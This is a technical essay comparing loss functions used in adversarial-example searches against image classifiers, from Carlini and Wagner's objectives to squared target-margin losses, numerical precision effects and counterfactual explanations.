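Carlini and Wagner chose the logit margin after comparing seven objectives, each of which should be zero or negative exactly when the classifier predicts the target class t. The table lists them as printed in the paper. P is the highest probability among the other classes minus p_t, the probability of t, and Z is the same difference in logits. (u)⁺ is max(u, 0), and softplus(u) = log(1 + exp(u)) is a smooth version of it. CE_t is the cross-entropy loss for the target class, −log p_t.

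The results are for 1,000 random MNIST cases. Each entry gives the mean L2 size of the successful perturbations and the share of searches that succeeded.

| Objective | Formula | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | −CE_t + 1 | 2.46, 100% | 4.35, 100% | 7.76, 100% |
| f2 | (P)⁺ | 4.55, 80% | 3.22, 44% | 2.93, 18% |
| f3 | softplus(P) − log 2 | 4.54, 77% | 3.47, 44% | 3.09, 17% |
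| f4 | (0.5 − p_t)⁺ | 5.01, 86% | 4.03, 55% | 3.55, 24% |
| f5 | −log(2p_t − 2) | 1.97, 100% | 3.58, 100% | 6.42, 100% |
| f6 | (Z)⁺ | 1.94, 100% | 3.47, 100% | 6.03, 100% |
| f7 | softplus(Z) − log 2 | 1.96, 100% | 3.53, 100% | 6.20, 100% |

These figures come from one of three methods that Carlini and Wagner tried for keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. With a random target, f2, f3 and f4 failed on many images under all three methods, while the other four objectives always succeeded. The small mean for f2 with the hardest target is misleading because it covers only the 18% of searches that worked, which were probably the easier ones. Among the objectives that never failed, f6 gave the smallest perturbations in all three columns, although f7 and f5 came close.

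The paper's text describes cross-entropy as the worst performer, but its table shows otherwise. The cross-entropy objective, f1, always succeeded, whereas the three objectives built on plain probabilities often failed. One of these three, f2, is the probability margin cut off at zero. Its poor result here doesn't contradict its later success in other work, because a loss that does badly when the search balances it against distance can still do well when the search stays within a fixed distance limit.

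Three of the printed formulas also break the condition that Carlini and Wagner set:

- f4 reaches zero only when the target's probability is at least 0.5, but a class can win with less. At (0.9, 0.55) in the example, the logits are 3, 2.8 and 3.3. The classifier predicts C with a probability of 0.426, yet f4 is still 0.074 for target C.
- f5 takes the logarithm of 2p_t − 2. Since no probability exceeds 1, this number is never positive and the logarithm doesn't exist. Without the "−2", the formula would reach zero at p_t = 0.5.
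- f1 has the wrong sign. As printed, it falls when the target becomes less probable.

Since f5 succeeded on every image, the experiments must have used a different formula for it. The simplest corrections would make f1 and f5 differ only by a constant, but they gave different results, so the code for f1 may not have matched the text either.

### Why the logit margin did well

Carlini and Wagner explain this by the constant c, which stays fixed during each run of the search. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the input doesn't move. If c is too large, the first steps follow the steepest decrease in the loss, regardless of distance, and the search ends with an unnecessarily large perturbation. A single value can work throughout only if the loss has a similar slope at the start and near the boundary.

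Carlini and Wagner checked how the target's logit changes along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. On the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the change was close to linear, with a correlation above 0.9. A loss built on logits therefore has a fairly steady slope. The target's probability follows an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at the start and steep near the boundary. Its average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. With f4, the loss weight c had to be about a million on average for the search to start moving, which is far too large for the later steps.

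This argument explains f4 well, but it is less convincing for cross-entropy, to which the paper also applies it. With C as the target at the origin, the derivative of p_C with respect to C's logit is only 0.04, while that of log p_C is 0.96, so taking the logarithm removes the flat stretch at the start. That may be why f5, which also uses a logarithm, did nearly as well as f6.

### What happens when the logits grow

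Ordinary training can scale up the logits without moving the boundary, so it matters how each loss responds to their scale. Multiplying the logits at the origin by ten changes them from 3, 1 and 0 to 30, 10 and 0.

| Quantity | Logits 3, 1, 0 | Logits 30, 10, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 2 | 20 |
| DLR | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.170 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Largest weight in the cross-entropy gradient | 0.156 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
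| Probability margin | 0.730 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Largest weight in the probability margin's gradient | 0.228 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Neural networks commonly run in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the largest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸. The computer therefore stores A's probability as exactly 1, and the weight on A's logit, p_A − 1, becomes zero. The weight on B's logit stays nonzero because 32-bit numbers can represent 2 × 10⁻⁹. The cross-entropy gradient thus loses the part that lowers the correct class's logit but keeps a tiny part that raises the rivals' logits. If the logits were multiplied by 100, B's probability would be about 10⁻⁸⁷, too small for the 32-bit format, and the whole gradient would be zero.

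The cross-entropy gradient also changes direction. At the original scale, it leans slightly towards C. At ten times the scale, it is about (4 × 10⁻⁸, 6 × 10⁻¹²), which points almost entirely towards B. The margin's gradient becomes ten times longer but keeps its direction, and DLR's gradient with respect to the input doesn't change.

Defensive distillation produced this effect in practice. The defence trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant and removes the division when the network is used. With a constant of 100, Carlini and Wagner measured the average sum of the absolute logits at 482, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. The defence had been reported to cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, which uses the logit margin, succeeded on every image they tried. With random targets, the mean perturbation rose from 1.76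 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The defence had mostly disabled the loss functions of earlier attacks, and the boundary was still close to the images.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the same problem on a later CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change any prediction, made the attack much more effective.

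Rescaling is therefore an alternative to replacing cross-entropy. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) examines the rounding error in cross-entropy gradients for targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after they succeed. It derives the scaling factor that minimizes the relative error and uses it in a loss called T-MIFPE, named after the earlier MIFPE loss ("minimize the impact of floating-point errors").

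### How the losses compare on defended networks

Published comparisons differ on how much the choice of loss matters. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) found that cross-entropy and the margin perform about equally well on most networks, and that the margin is slightly better on some. They usually start with the margin.

Croce and Hein found a larger difference across 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. They used their own version of projected gradient descent, which adjusts its step size automatically. The networks' average accuracy under attack was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with DLR, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. On individual networks, the margin left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower. For networks trained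 against L2 attacks, the choice of loss made little difference. The two papers are compatible if most networks respond similarly to all the losses and a minority respond very differently. Croce and Hein's collection included several defences that hide or distort gradients.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues found that the probability margin did better still. They ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent with each of four losses on 29 of the highest-ranked networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers. The L∞ limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The probability margin gave the lowest accuracy on every network. Its accuracy was 0.03 to 1.56 percentage points below that of the next-best loss, with an average gap of 1.22 points on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues attribute the larger gain on ImageNet to its number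 of classes, which is consistent with this loss using all the logits.

However, their results also include MIFPE, which they leave out of that comparison. The table shows accuracy under attack for four of the 29 networks.

| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet with 88.74% clean accuracy | 68.63% | 68.49% | 67.83% | 67.08% | 66.41% |
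| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.98% | 37.20% | 36.72% | 36.03% | 35.42% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.47% | 59.80% | 59.31% | 57.97% | 57.58% |
| ImageNet, "Mixing" | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% | 62.53% |

With the same kind of search, MIFPE found more errors than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 networks. The exception is the network in the last row, where MIFPE missed errors amounting to over 3 percentage points. The headline comparison therefore overstates the case for using the probability margin in a plain search.

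Xie and colleagues' full attack adds a first stage in which some runs only raise p_r and others only lower p_y. The runs then switch to the difference between the two. This attack beat MIFPE on all 29 networks. Network accuracy under it was at most 0.37 percentage points higher than under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's collection of four attacks, and it took about 3% of the time. Its strength comes partly from the two-stage procedure, which Xie and colleagues adapted from an earlier attack that used the logit margin and was at most 0.55 points weaker.

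The ranking also depends on how one limits the perturbations. In a newer comparison, *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* tested cross-entropy and DLR with Croce and Hein's search. When every image had the same limit, DLR was stronger on all three networks reported in detail. On CIFAR-100, for example, it reduced accuracy to 28.85%, compared with 33.55% for cross-entropy. The paper then let the images share one budget, so that small perturbations of some images could offset large ones elsewhere. With a limit on the average squared size, cross-entropy gave the lower mean accuracy on all three datasets. Over ten CIFAR-10 networks, the mean was 40.41% for cross-entropy and 43.40% for DLR. Under a shared budget, an attack benefits from finding errors close to the original image, and cross-entropy seems to have found more of these.

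### When a higher loss doesn't mean an error

A search can raise its loss without finding an error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* analyses this by comparing the possible loss values for correct and wrong predictions. With K classes, the cross-entropy of a correct prediction ranges from 0 to log K, while that of a wrong prediction can be as low as log 2. The two ranges overlap from log 2 to log K, or about 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes. With two classes, they meet only at log 2.

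The example has such an overlap near the corner where all three classes tie. At (0.95, 0.48), the logits are 3, 2.9 and 2.88, so the prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is 1.03. At (1.05, 0), the logits are 3, 3.1 and 0, so the prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.77. A search that returns the input with the highest cross-entropy would discard the misclassified input and keep the correctly classified one. Gowal and colleagues' version of projected gradient descent avoids this by using the surrogate only to choose steps and the prediction to decide which input to keep.

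The margin and DLR don't have this overlap, because zero separates correct from wrong predictions. If the lowest margin within the limit is positive, no adversarial example exists there, and if it is negative, the input with that margin is adversarial. The same holds for the probability margin, which always has the same sign as m. However, these conclusions require the true minimum, which a gradient search may not find.

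Even with these losses, averaging over many inputs can make a worse classifier score higher than a better one. Suppose one classifier has a worst-case margin of 0.5 on each of ten inputs, so it is always right. Another has a margin of −0.1 on nine inputs and 10 on the tenth. The second classifier is wrong on nine of the ten inputs, yet its average margin is 0.91, higher than the first classifier's 0.5.

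*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that a better surrogate can't fix this. A worst-case average loss ranks classifiers in the same order as their worst-case error rates on every dataset only if, for each class, the loss has one value for all correct predictions and a higher value for all wrong ones, with the same gap for every class. Such a loss is the error count with constants added, and it gives a search no gradient to follow. The paper also proves that with cross-entropy, the margin or DLR, a classifier that is wrong almost everywhere within the limit can have a lower worst-case loss than one that is never wrong there. These proofs construct both the data and the classifiers, so they don't establish how often such reversals occur. Among trained CIFAR-10 networks, the paper found one with both higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy loss than a reference network.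 The mismatch matters little in practice if people use the surrogate to find candidates and then count the errors, but it can matter a lot if they report the surrogate's average as a measure of robustness.

### Which loss suits which search

For a search that balances the loss against the size of the perturbation, the logit margin cut off at zero is the choice best supported by the evidence. Its slope stays fairly steady until the input reaches the boundary, where the loss becomes zero and stops pushing the input further. A larger κ helps when the adversarial example must also fool another network, as long as κ is set relative to the scale of the logits.

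For a search within a fixed limit, the probability margin and rescaled cross-entropy have the best recent results. However, all 29 networks in that comparison had undergone adversarial training, and the results may not carry over to networks with very large logits, where the gradients of the probability margin and ordinary cross-entropy both vanish. The logit margin and DLR are safer choices for such networks, and DLR's steps also don't depend on the logits' scale. Cross-entropy without rescaling is still useful because it pushes the input towards every rival class at once.

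If the network is unfamiliar, it is better to run more than one loss than to try to pick the best. AutoAttack includes both a cross-entropy search and a DLR search for this reason. Xie and colleagues also found that different losses expose different errors. When they supplemented their own attack with a DLR search that targets one rival class at a time, accuracy on the ten CIFAR-10 networks fell by up to another 0.52 percentage points.

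## Squared losses around a small target margin

A search can also aim for a chosen value of the margin. The squared target loss is

L(x) = (m(x) − τ)²

where τ (tau), the target margin, is the value of m at which the loss is zero. With τ = −0.1, minimising L moves an input to where its strongest rival leads the correct class by 0.1. Unlike Carlini and Wagner's cut-off loss, L also pulls the input back if the margin falls below τ.

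Few published papers seem to use exactly this loss with a multi-class margin. The closest precedents have two classes or a single score, and most come from research on explaining automated decisions. The multi-class formulas below are therefore calculated from the definition rather than found by experiment, and most treat the margin as linear near the input.

### What the square does

The gradient of the loss is

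∇L = 2(m − τ)∇m

Gradient descent moves the input a short way against this gradient. The step lowers the margin m if it is above τ and raises it if it is below, because the factor (m − τ) changes sign at τ. The steps get shorter as m approaches τ because the factor shrinks to zero.

In the three-class example with τ = −0.1, m is 2 at the origin and ∇L is (−8.4, 0), so a step raises x₁ and moves the input towards the boundary with B. At (0, 0.6), the classifier already predicts C. Here m is −0.6 and ∇L is (0, 6), so a step lowers x₂ and moves the input back towards the boundary.

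The next table compares the squared loss with three alternatives. The last three columns give the derivative of each loss with respect to m when τ = −0.1. Descent lowers the margin where the derivative is positive and raises it where the derivative is negative.

| Loss | Formula | At m = 2 | At m = 0.2 | At m = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | (m − τ)² | 4.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| Absolute | \|m − τ\| | 1 | 1 | −1 |
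| Hinge | max(m − τ, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squared hinge | max(m − τ, 0)² | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0 |

With τ = −κ, the hinge is Carlini and Wagner's cut-off loss plus a constant. The absolute loss is equally steep at every distance from the target, so a search with a fixed step size keeps jumping from one side to the other. The squared loss flattens near the target, so the search can settle there, but only if it uses the length of the gradient. Many attacks use only the signs of the gradient's entries, which are the same for both losses.

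The squared loss penalizes gaps on both sides of the target, which helps when the margin is a nonlinear function of the input. Suppose that C's logit is 6x₂ + 24x₂², that C is the chosen rival, and that a search from the origin uses the initial slope to step to the point where it predicts a gap of −0.1 between A and C. The step ends at x₂ = 0.517, where the actual gap is −6.5. Both hinges are zero there, so the search stops at about twice the necessary distance. With the squared loss, further steps of the same kind move the search back to 0.309, then 0.259, then 0.256, where the gap is very close to −0.1.

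### A first-order step to the target

The Gauss–Newton method, a standard way to minimise squares, generates the steps in that example. It replaces the quantity inside the square with a linear approximation and minimises the result. Writing g for ∇m, the approximate loss after a perturbation δ is (m + g · δ − τ)². This is zero whenever g · δ = τ − m, and the shortest such δ in the L2 norm is

δ = −(m − τ) g / ‖g‖²

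This is the first-order step to the boundary from the distance estimate, with the target margin changed from zero to τ. Starting from the origin with τ = −0.1, the step is δ = (1.05, 0), and the margin there is exactly −0.1.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Béthune, Novello and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula with τ = −ε to make artificial abnormal examples close to the boundary. Training the networks to separate normal examples, such as pictures of one digit, from everything else requires these abnormal examples. The procedure starts from random points and takes small steps, each a fraction of the full step to the level −ε. A random factor for each point spreads the results along the path to the boundary. Fewer than 16 steps were enough to make good examples.

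Béthune and colleagues derive the step from the Newton–Raphson method for solving equations, without mentioning a squared loss. The two derivations agree because solving m = τ and minimising (m − τ)² lead to the same linear equation. Their setting has a single score, so there is no strongest rival that can change between steps.

### Step sizes for gradient descent

Plain gradient descent replaces x with x − 2η(m − τ)g, where η is the step size. If the margin is linear, g is constant and every step multiplies the remaining error by the same number:

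m_new − τ = (1 − 2η‖g‖²)(m − τ)

The error shrinks only if this number lies between −1 and 1, which requires a step size below 1/‖g‖². With a step size of half that limit, the number is zero and one step reaches the target, as the Gauss–Newton step does.

In the example, ‖g‖² is 4 where B is the strongest rival and 36 where C is, so the limits on the step size are 0.25 and about 0.028. A step size of 0.1 is small enough for B but too large for C. From (0, 0.4), where m is 0.6, the first step with τ = −0.1 goes to x₂ = 1.24 and a margin of −4.44. The second goes back to x₂ = −3.97, where C's logit is so low that B becomes the strongest rival. The search then converges on (1.05, −3.97). The loss there is zero and the prediction is wrong, but the perturbation is about 4.5 long, and a length of 0.12 towards C would have reached the target.

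Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies ‖g‖² by 100, so the largest safe step size becomes 100 times smaller. The Gauss–Newton step divides by ‖g‖², so it adjusts automatically. This makes it safer than a single step size for a batch of images with very different gradients.

### Which sign the target should have

With a step size of 0.1 and τ = 0, gradient descent from the origin passes through margins of 2, 0.4, 0.08 and 0.016. Each step gets closer to the boundary with B but never crosses it. With τ = −0.1, the margins are 2, 0.32 and −0.016, so the second step produces an error.

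Even if a search reached a margin of exactly zero, the predicted class would be undefined. At (1, 0), A and B both have a logit of 3. Software usually returns whichever tied class is listed first, so reordering the classes could change the prediction. A search for adversarial examples should therefore use a slightly negative target. *An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) similarly uses a small negative offset.

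A target of zero suits tasks such as measuring the boundary's slope, where the label of the final input does not matter. A slightly positive target produces inputs that the classifier barely gets right. Positive and negative targets can also be used together to find points on either side of the boundary. Starting from the origin, τ = 0.1 leads to (0.95, 0) and τ = −0.1 leads to (1.05, 0), so the straight line between these points must cross the boundary.

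Moving the target further from zero lengthens the perturbation. The perturbation extends past the boundary by an L2 distance of about |τ|/‖g‖. For another norm, the dual norm of g replaces ‖g‖. With τ = −0.1, the extra distance is 0.05 towards B and 0.017 towards C. With τ = −2, it is 1 towards B, which doubles the length of the perturbation.

The squared loss doesn't measure distance, so every input with m = τ has the same loss. Minimizing it from the origin leads to an input on B's side at a distance of 1.05, although an input with the same margin lies on C's side at a distance of 0.517. The search needs a second term to favor small perturbations.

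### The bias from a distance penalty

The simplest second term is the squared length of the perturbation. The search then minimises

‖δ‖² + c(m − τ)²

where the constant c sets the weight of the margin loss. The two terms pull in opposite directions, so the search stops before the margin reaches τ. For a linear margin, the size of the shortfall follows in two steps.

Let m₀ be the starting margin, so that m = m₀ + g · δ. Setting the gradient with respect to δ to zero gives δ = −c(m − τ)g. Substituting this δ into the formula for m gives m = m₀ − c‖g‖²(m − τ), and therefore

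m − τ = (m₀ − τ) / (1 + c‖g‖²)

The final margin is negative only if τ < −m₀/(c‖g‖²).

Suppose that only x₁ may change, so that the search heads for B, with m₀ = 2 and ‖g‖² = 4.

| Weight c | Final margin with τ = 0 | Final margin with τ = −0.1 | τ must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0.049 | −0.049 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 0.005 | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | −0.0995 | −0.0005 |

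With τ = 0, the classifier stays correct however large c is. With τ = −0.1 and c = 10, the input crosses the boundary but stops about halfway to the target margin. With the same τ and c = 1, the input does not cross the boundary.

Raising c reduces the bias but slows the search. With both terms, gradient descent on a linear margin is stable only for step sizes below 1/(1 + c‖g‖²), which is about 0.024 for c = 10 and 0.00025 for c = 1,000. Only the distance term acts on the part of a perturbation parallel to the boundary. With c = 1,000, it removes at most 0.05% of that part per step, so correcting a sideways drift takes thousands of steps.

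One can also keep c moderate and move the target. To finish at −0.1 with c = 10, the formula gives τ = −0.1525. On a real network the slope changes during the search, so the target needs correcting after each run. The augmented Lagrangian method, a standard technique for constrained optimisation, makes such corrections automatically.

### Exact and quadratic penalties

The hinge doesn't have this bias once c is large enough, as in the earlier example with C as the target. With B as the target and τ = 0, x₁² + c max(2 − 2x₁, 0) has its minimum at x₁ = c when c < 1, and exactly on the boundary when c ≥ 1. Optimisation researchers call such a penalty exact, because a finite weight is enough to satisfy the constraint. For a general linear margin, the smallest sufficient weight is 2m₀/‖g‖².

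The hinge can outweigh the distance term because it keeps its full slope right up to the boundary. The slope of a squared loss shrinks to zero at the target, so the distance term always outweighs it just before that point. The squared hinge therefore has the same bias as the squared loss, while the absolute loss is exact, like the hinge.

The hinge is exact because it has a kink, but the kink also keeps gradient descent with a fixed step size from settling. With c = 10 and a step size of 0.01, each step near x₁ = 1 moves forward by 0.18 when short of the boundary and back by only 0.02 when past it. Shrinking the step size over time, or keeping the closest error found so far, fixes this. An exact penalty with a target of zero stops at a tie, so the hinge also needs a small negative target. With τ = −0.1, its minimum has a margin of exactly −0.1 for any c of at least 1.05.

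The hinge loss is therefore the better penalty for finding the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The squared loss is more useful when the margin has to take a particular value, or when the search has to recover from overshooting.

### Counterfactual explanations

Squared losses with a distance penalty are common in research on counterfactual explanations. Such an explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for an automated decision to turn out another way. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got one on £45,000. To find such changes, they minimise

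λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model's score, y′ is the desired score, d measures the distance between the original input x and the changed input x′, and λ plays the role of c. The method solves for x′, increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. It starts from several random points because a search can get stuck in a local minimum.

In one of their examples, a small network predicts a woman's risk of diabetes as a score between 0 and 1, and the search looks for changes that would give her a score of 0.5. All three published explanations end at 0.51. According to one, her score would be 0.51 if her serum insulin level were 154.3. In a two-class prediction, that score is a margin of log(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, in favour of diabetes. A woman who started with a score above 0.51 would therefore still be on the same side of the boundary. A finite λ leaves gaps of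 this kind, but a loose stopping rule could too, and the paper doesn't explain why the scores miss 0.5.

The distance in that example is a weighted L1 norm, not a squared length, and this changes the bias. For a linear margin and a penalty of ‖δ‖ + c(m − τ)², the remaining gap is

m − τ = 1 / (2c‖g‖_*)

where ‖g‖_* is the dual norm of g. The gap no longer depends on the starting margin. Towards B with c = 10, it is 0.025 from any starting point further away than that. If the starting margin is already within 0.025 of the target, the input doesn't move at all.

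*Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) applies the same squared loss to loan decisions and raises λ while the gap exceeds a tolerance. Other methods keep λ fixed. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defends a fixed λ partly by arguing that an exact constraint may have no solution when the model is nonlinear or its predictions are noisy. However, if λ is fixed and the target is exactly on the boundary of a linear model, the input stops short of the boundary, so the target has to be set past it.

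#### From probabilities to logits

Later papers state the loss in logits. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) write it as (f(x′) − s)² + λd(x, x′), where f is now a logit and s = 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. With two classes, this logit is the margin up to sign, so the first term is the squared target loss, with s corresponding to τ.

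Using logits avoids the near-zero gradients that hampered Carlini and Wagner's probability-based losses. At a logit of 10, the squared error of the logit from zero has a slope of 20, compared with 0.00005 for the squared error of the probability from 0.5.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also derive the best perturbation for a linear score with weights w. In simplified form it is

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

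which agrees with the bias formula above when c = 1/λ. They then claim that λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1) makes the search reach s exactly. This claim is wrong, because a line of algebra in their appendix drops a factor of 1/λ. Towards B, ‖w‖² is 4 and the recommended λ is 4/3, so c is 0.75 and the margin falls from 2 only to 0.5. A linear score reaches the target only in the limit as λ goes to zero. The paper uses its value of λ to show that this method, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack can give identical results. Its comparison with DeepFool still works in the limit of vanishing λ, with s = 0.

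λ is also easy to adjust in the wrong direction, because its position differs between formulas. Wachter and colleagues multiply the margin loss by λ, so raising it brings the score closer to the target. Pawelczyk and colleagues multiply the distance by λ, so lowering it has that effect, although their text says to increase it.

#### One-sided losses and true labels

Some methods use a hinge loss instead of a squared loss. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) compares four methods, three with a squared loss and one, DiCE, with a hinge loss. DiCE produces several explanations for the same decision, and *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still includes it as a baseline. A one-sided loss makes sense here because a loan applicant whose score is well above the threshold has no reason to want it lower.

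Wachter and colleagues describe DeepFool's perturbation as "a counterfactual by a different name". Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, agree that both searches minimise similar objectives, but distinguish the results by their true labels. An adversarial example changes the model's prediction and makes it wrong, whereas useful advice to a loan applicant should also change what a human expert would decide. The squared loss can't be used to separate these cases, because it depends only on the model's score. In the 2024 paper's experiments, the choice of model often mattered more than the choice of cost function.

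### How large the target should be

Like κ, the target margin has to suit the scale of the logits. In *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) found that two networks trained on ImageNet had very different logit distributions, and that the distributions also differed between classes of the same network. A sensible starting point is a small fraction, such as 1%, of the typical margin of correctly classified inputs.

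Dividing |τ| by the gradient norm gives the approximate distance of this target from the boundary. If the search may go at most a distance e beyond the boundary, |τ| should therefore be no more than e‖g‖, where g is the gradient near the boundary and its norm is the dual of the one used for distance. Béthune and colleagues train their networks to keep the gradient norm close to 1, so a level of −0.05 lies about 0.05 outside the boundary. They tried values of 0.01, 0.05, 0.2 and 1 on tabular data, and report that choosing a separate value for each CIFAR-10 class improved their results considerably.

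A distance penalty also sets a minimum for |τ|, which must exceed m₀/(c‖g‖²). Towards B with c = 10, the minimum is 0.05. If the search may go 0.05 past the boundary, the maximum is 0.1, so a target of −0.1 is just within range. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, c is too small.

Numerical precision also limits how small the target margin can be. Many networks run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only about two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so if the two highest logits are in this range, the margin can be 0 or −0.125 but no value in between. With τ = −0.01, the loss is 0.0001 at a margin of 0 and about 0.013 at −0.125. The loss is therefore lowest at an exact tie, which the target was supposed to prevent, and its small value can be mistaken for success.

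The value −0.125 is the better of the two only if the target is below −0.0625. A target of several times the spacing is safer, because rounding errors also build up in earlier layers. For logits of the same size, the spacing is about 0.016 in float16, the other common 16-bit format, and about 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic. Running the search in 32-bit arithmetic is usually better than enlarging the target. Converting the logits to 32 bits at the end doesn't help, because it doesn't restore the lost digits.

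### Larger targets and transfer to other networks

An adversarial example just past one network's boundary may be on the correct side of another's. Carlini and Wagner found that raising the margin κ made their examples more likely to fool a second network, and later studies support this.

Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, studied networks that detect manipulated photographs. They changed several attacks to stop only when the wrong class led by a required amount, then tested the resulting images on a network with a different design. The table shows two of these experiments, in which the networks detect median filtering, a way of smoothing an image. The I-FGSM attack repeats small steps based on the signs of the gradient. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, falls as the perturbation grows.

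| Attacked network, tested network | Margin must be below | Success on tested network, Carlini–Wagner | Success on tested network, I-FGSM | PSNR, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGnet, BSnet | 0 | 8.4% | 27.2% | 69.1 dB |
| VGGnet, BSnet | −12 | 50.6% | 71.0% | 54.6 dB |
| VGGnet, BSnet | −13 | 91.2% | 96.4% | 48.1 dB |
| BSnet, BC+net | 0 | 0.2% | 23.2% | 72.0 dB |
| BSnet, BC+net | −50 | 56.0% | 60.6% | 52.2 dB |
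| BSnet, BC+net | −100 | 83.6% | 85.4% | 45.2 dB |

The attacks needed a lead of 13 on one network and 100 on the other to reach comparable success rates, which is strong evidence against using one target for all networks. Larger leads also required larger changes to the image. As the PSNR fell from 69.1 to 48.1 dB, the typical change to a pixel became about 11 times as large, although a PSNR above 40 dB still indicates a picture close to the original. For networks that detect resizing, the largest leads raised success from 0–2% to 52–84%, but the PSNR fell to about 30 dB.

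Larger perturbations might transfer better even without a larger lead. Li and colleagues partly address this by comparing their results with an attack that randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. When they made examples on VGGnet and tested them on BSnet, that attack succeeded on 86.8% of images at 41.4 dB. I-FGSM with a lead of 13 succeeded on 96.4% at 42.5 dB, a slightly smaller perturbation. In the second pair of networks, both methods succeeded on 85.4% of images, and the one with the larger lead again distorted them less.

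A high κ in Carlini and Wagner's loss didn't always produce the requested lead, so Li and colleagues added their stopping rule to that attack too. A squared loss with τ = −13 could also fall short of its target if the search included a distance penalty. Guaranteeing a lead therefore requires checking the final margin.

*Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks in which examples made on one network are meant to make another predict a chosen class. With cross-entropy, the chosen class's logit lead over the others rose quickly, then levelled off at around 10 as the gradient faded. A loss that raises the chosen class's logit directly kept increasing the lead, and examples made with it on one ImageNet network fooled another far more often than those made with cross-entropy. That loss also raised the logits of other classes, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate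 the effect of the lead.

Weng and colleagues then modified cross-entropy. One version divides all the logits by a constant, such as 5 or 20, so that the chosen class's lead can grow much larger before the gradient becomes small. Another divides them by the current gap between the two highest logits, which keeps the chosen class's probability below 0.731 once it has the highest logit. They report that these changes improve transfer on ImageNet compared with earlier methods. A squared loss with a small target margin would be a poor choice for transfer, since it would pull the inputs most likely to transfer back toward the decision boundary.

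A very large margin can make an adversarial example detectable. Ozbulak and colleagues found that an attack can keep raising the winning logit long after the predicted probability has reached 100%. For each class, they set a limit equal to the upper quartile of the logits of genuine images plus k times the interquartile range. With k = 5, no genuine image in their tests exceeded the limit in any of five networks, but heavily optimised adversarial examples did. A two-sided loss with a moderate target would make such extreme logits less likely, but it controls only the difference between two logits, so both could still be unusually high.

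## Finding the nearest misclassified input

A minimum-norm search looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. For an input x, the problem is to

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) ≤ 0, with x + δ a valid input

A picture is a valid input if every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Limits like this can change the solution. In the three-class example, the solution from the origin is (0, 0.5), on the boundary with C. If x₂ could not exceed 0.4, no valid input would be classified as C, and the nearest solution would be (1, 0), on the boundary with B.

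The length of δ is easy to minimise, but the set of misclassified inputs can have almost any shape, so a search can settle on a boundary point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest overall. Any misclassified input found gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. When two searches succeed on the same input, the shorter perturbation gives the tighter bound. Most methods aim slightly past the boundary or check the final prediction, because a tie isn't a definite error.

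### Carlini and Wagner's penalty method

The earliest attack on neural networks, by Szegedy and colleagues, replaced the constraint with a penalty and minimised a weighted sum of squared distance and a loss such as cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but replaced the loss with the logit margin for a target class t, cut off at zero and multiplied by the constant c. The search has two loops:

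1. Choose a value of c.
2. Minimise the sum with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each coordinate.
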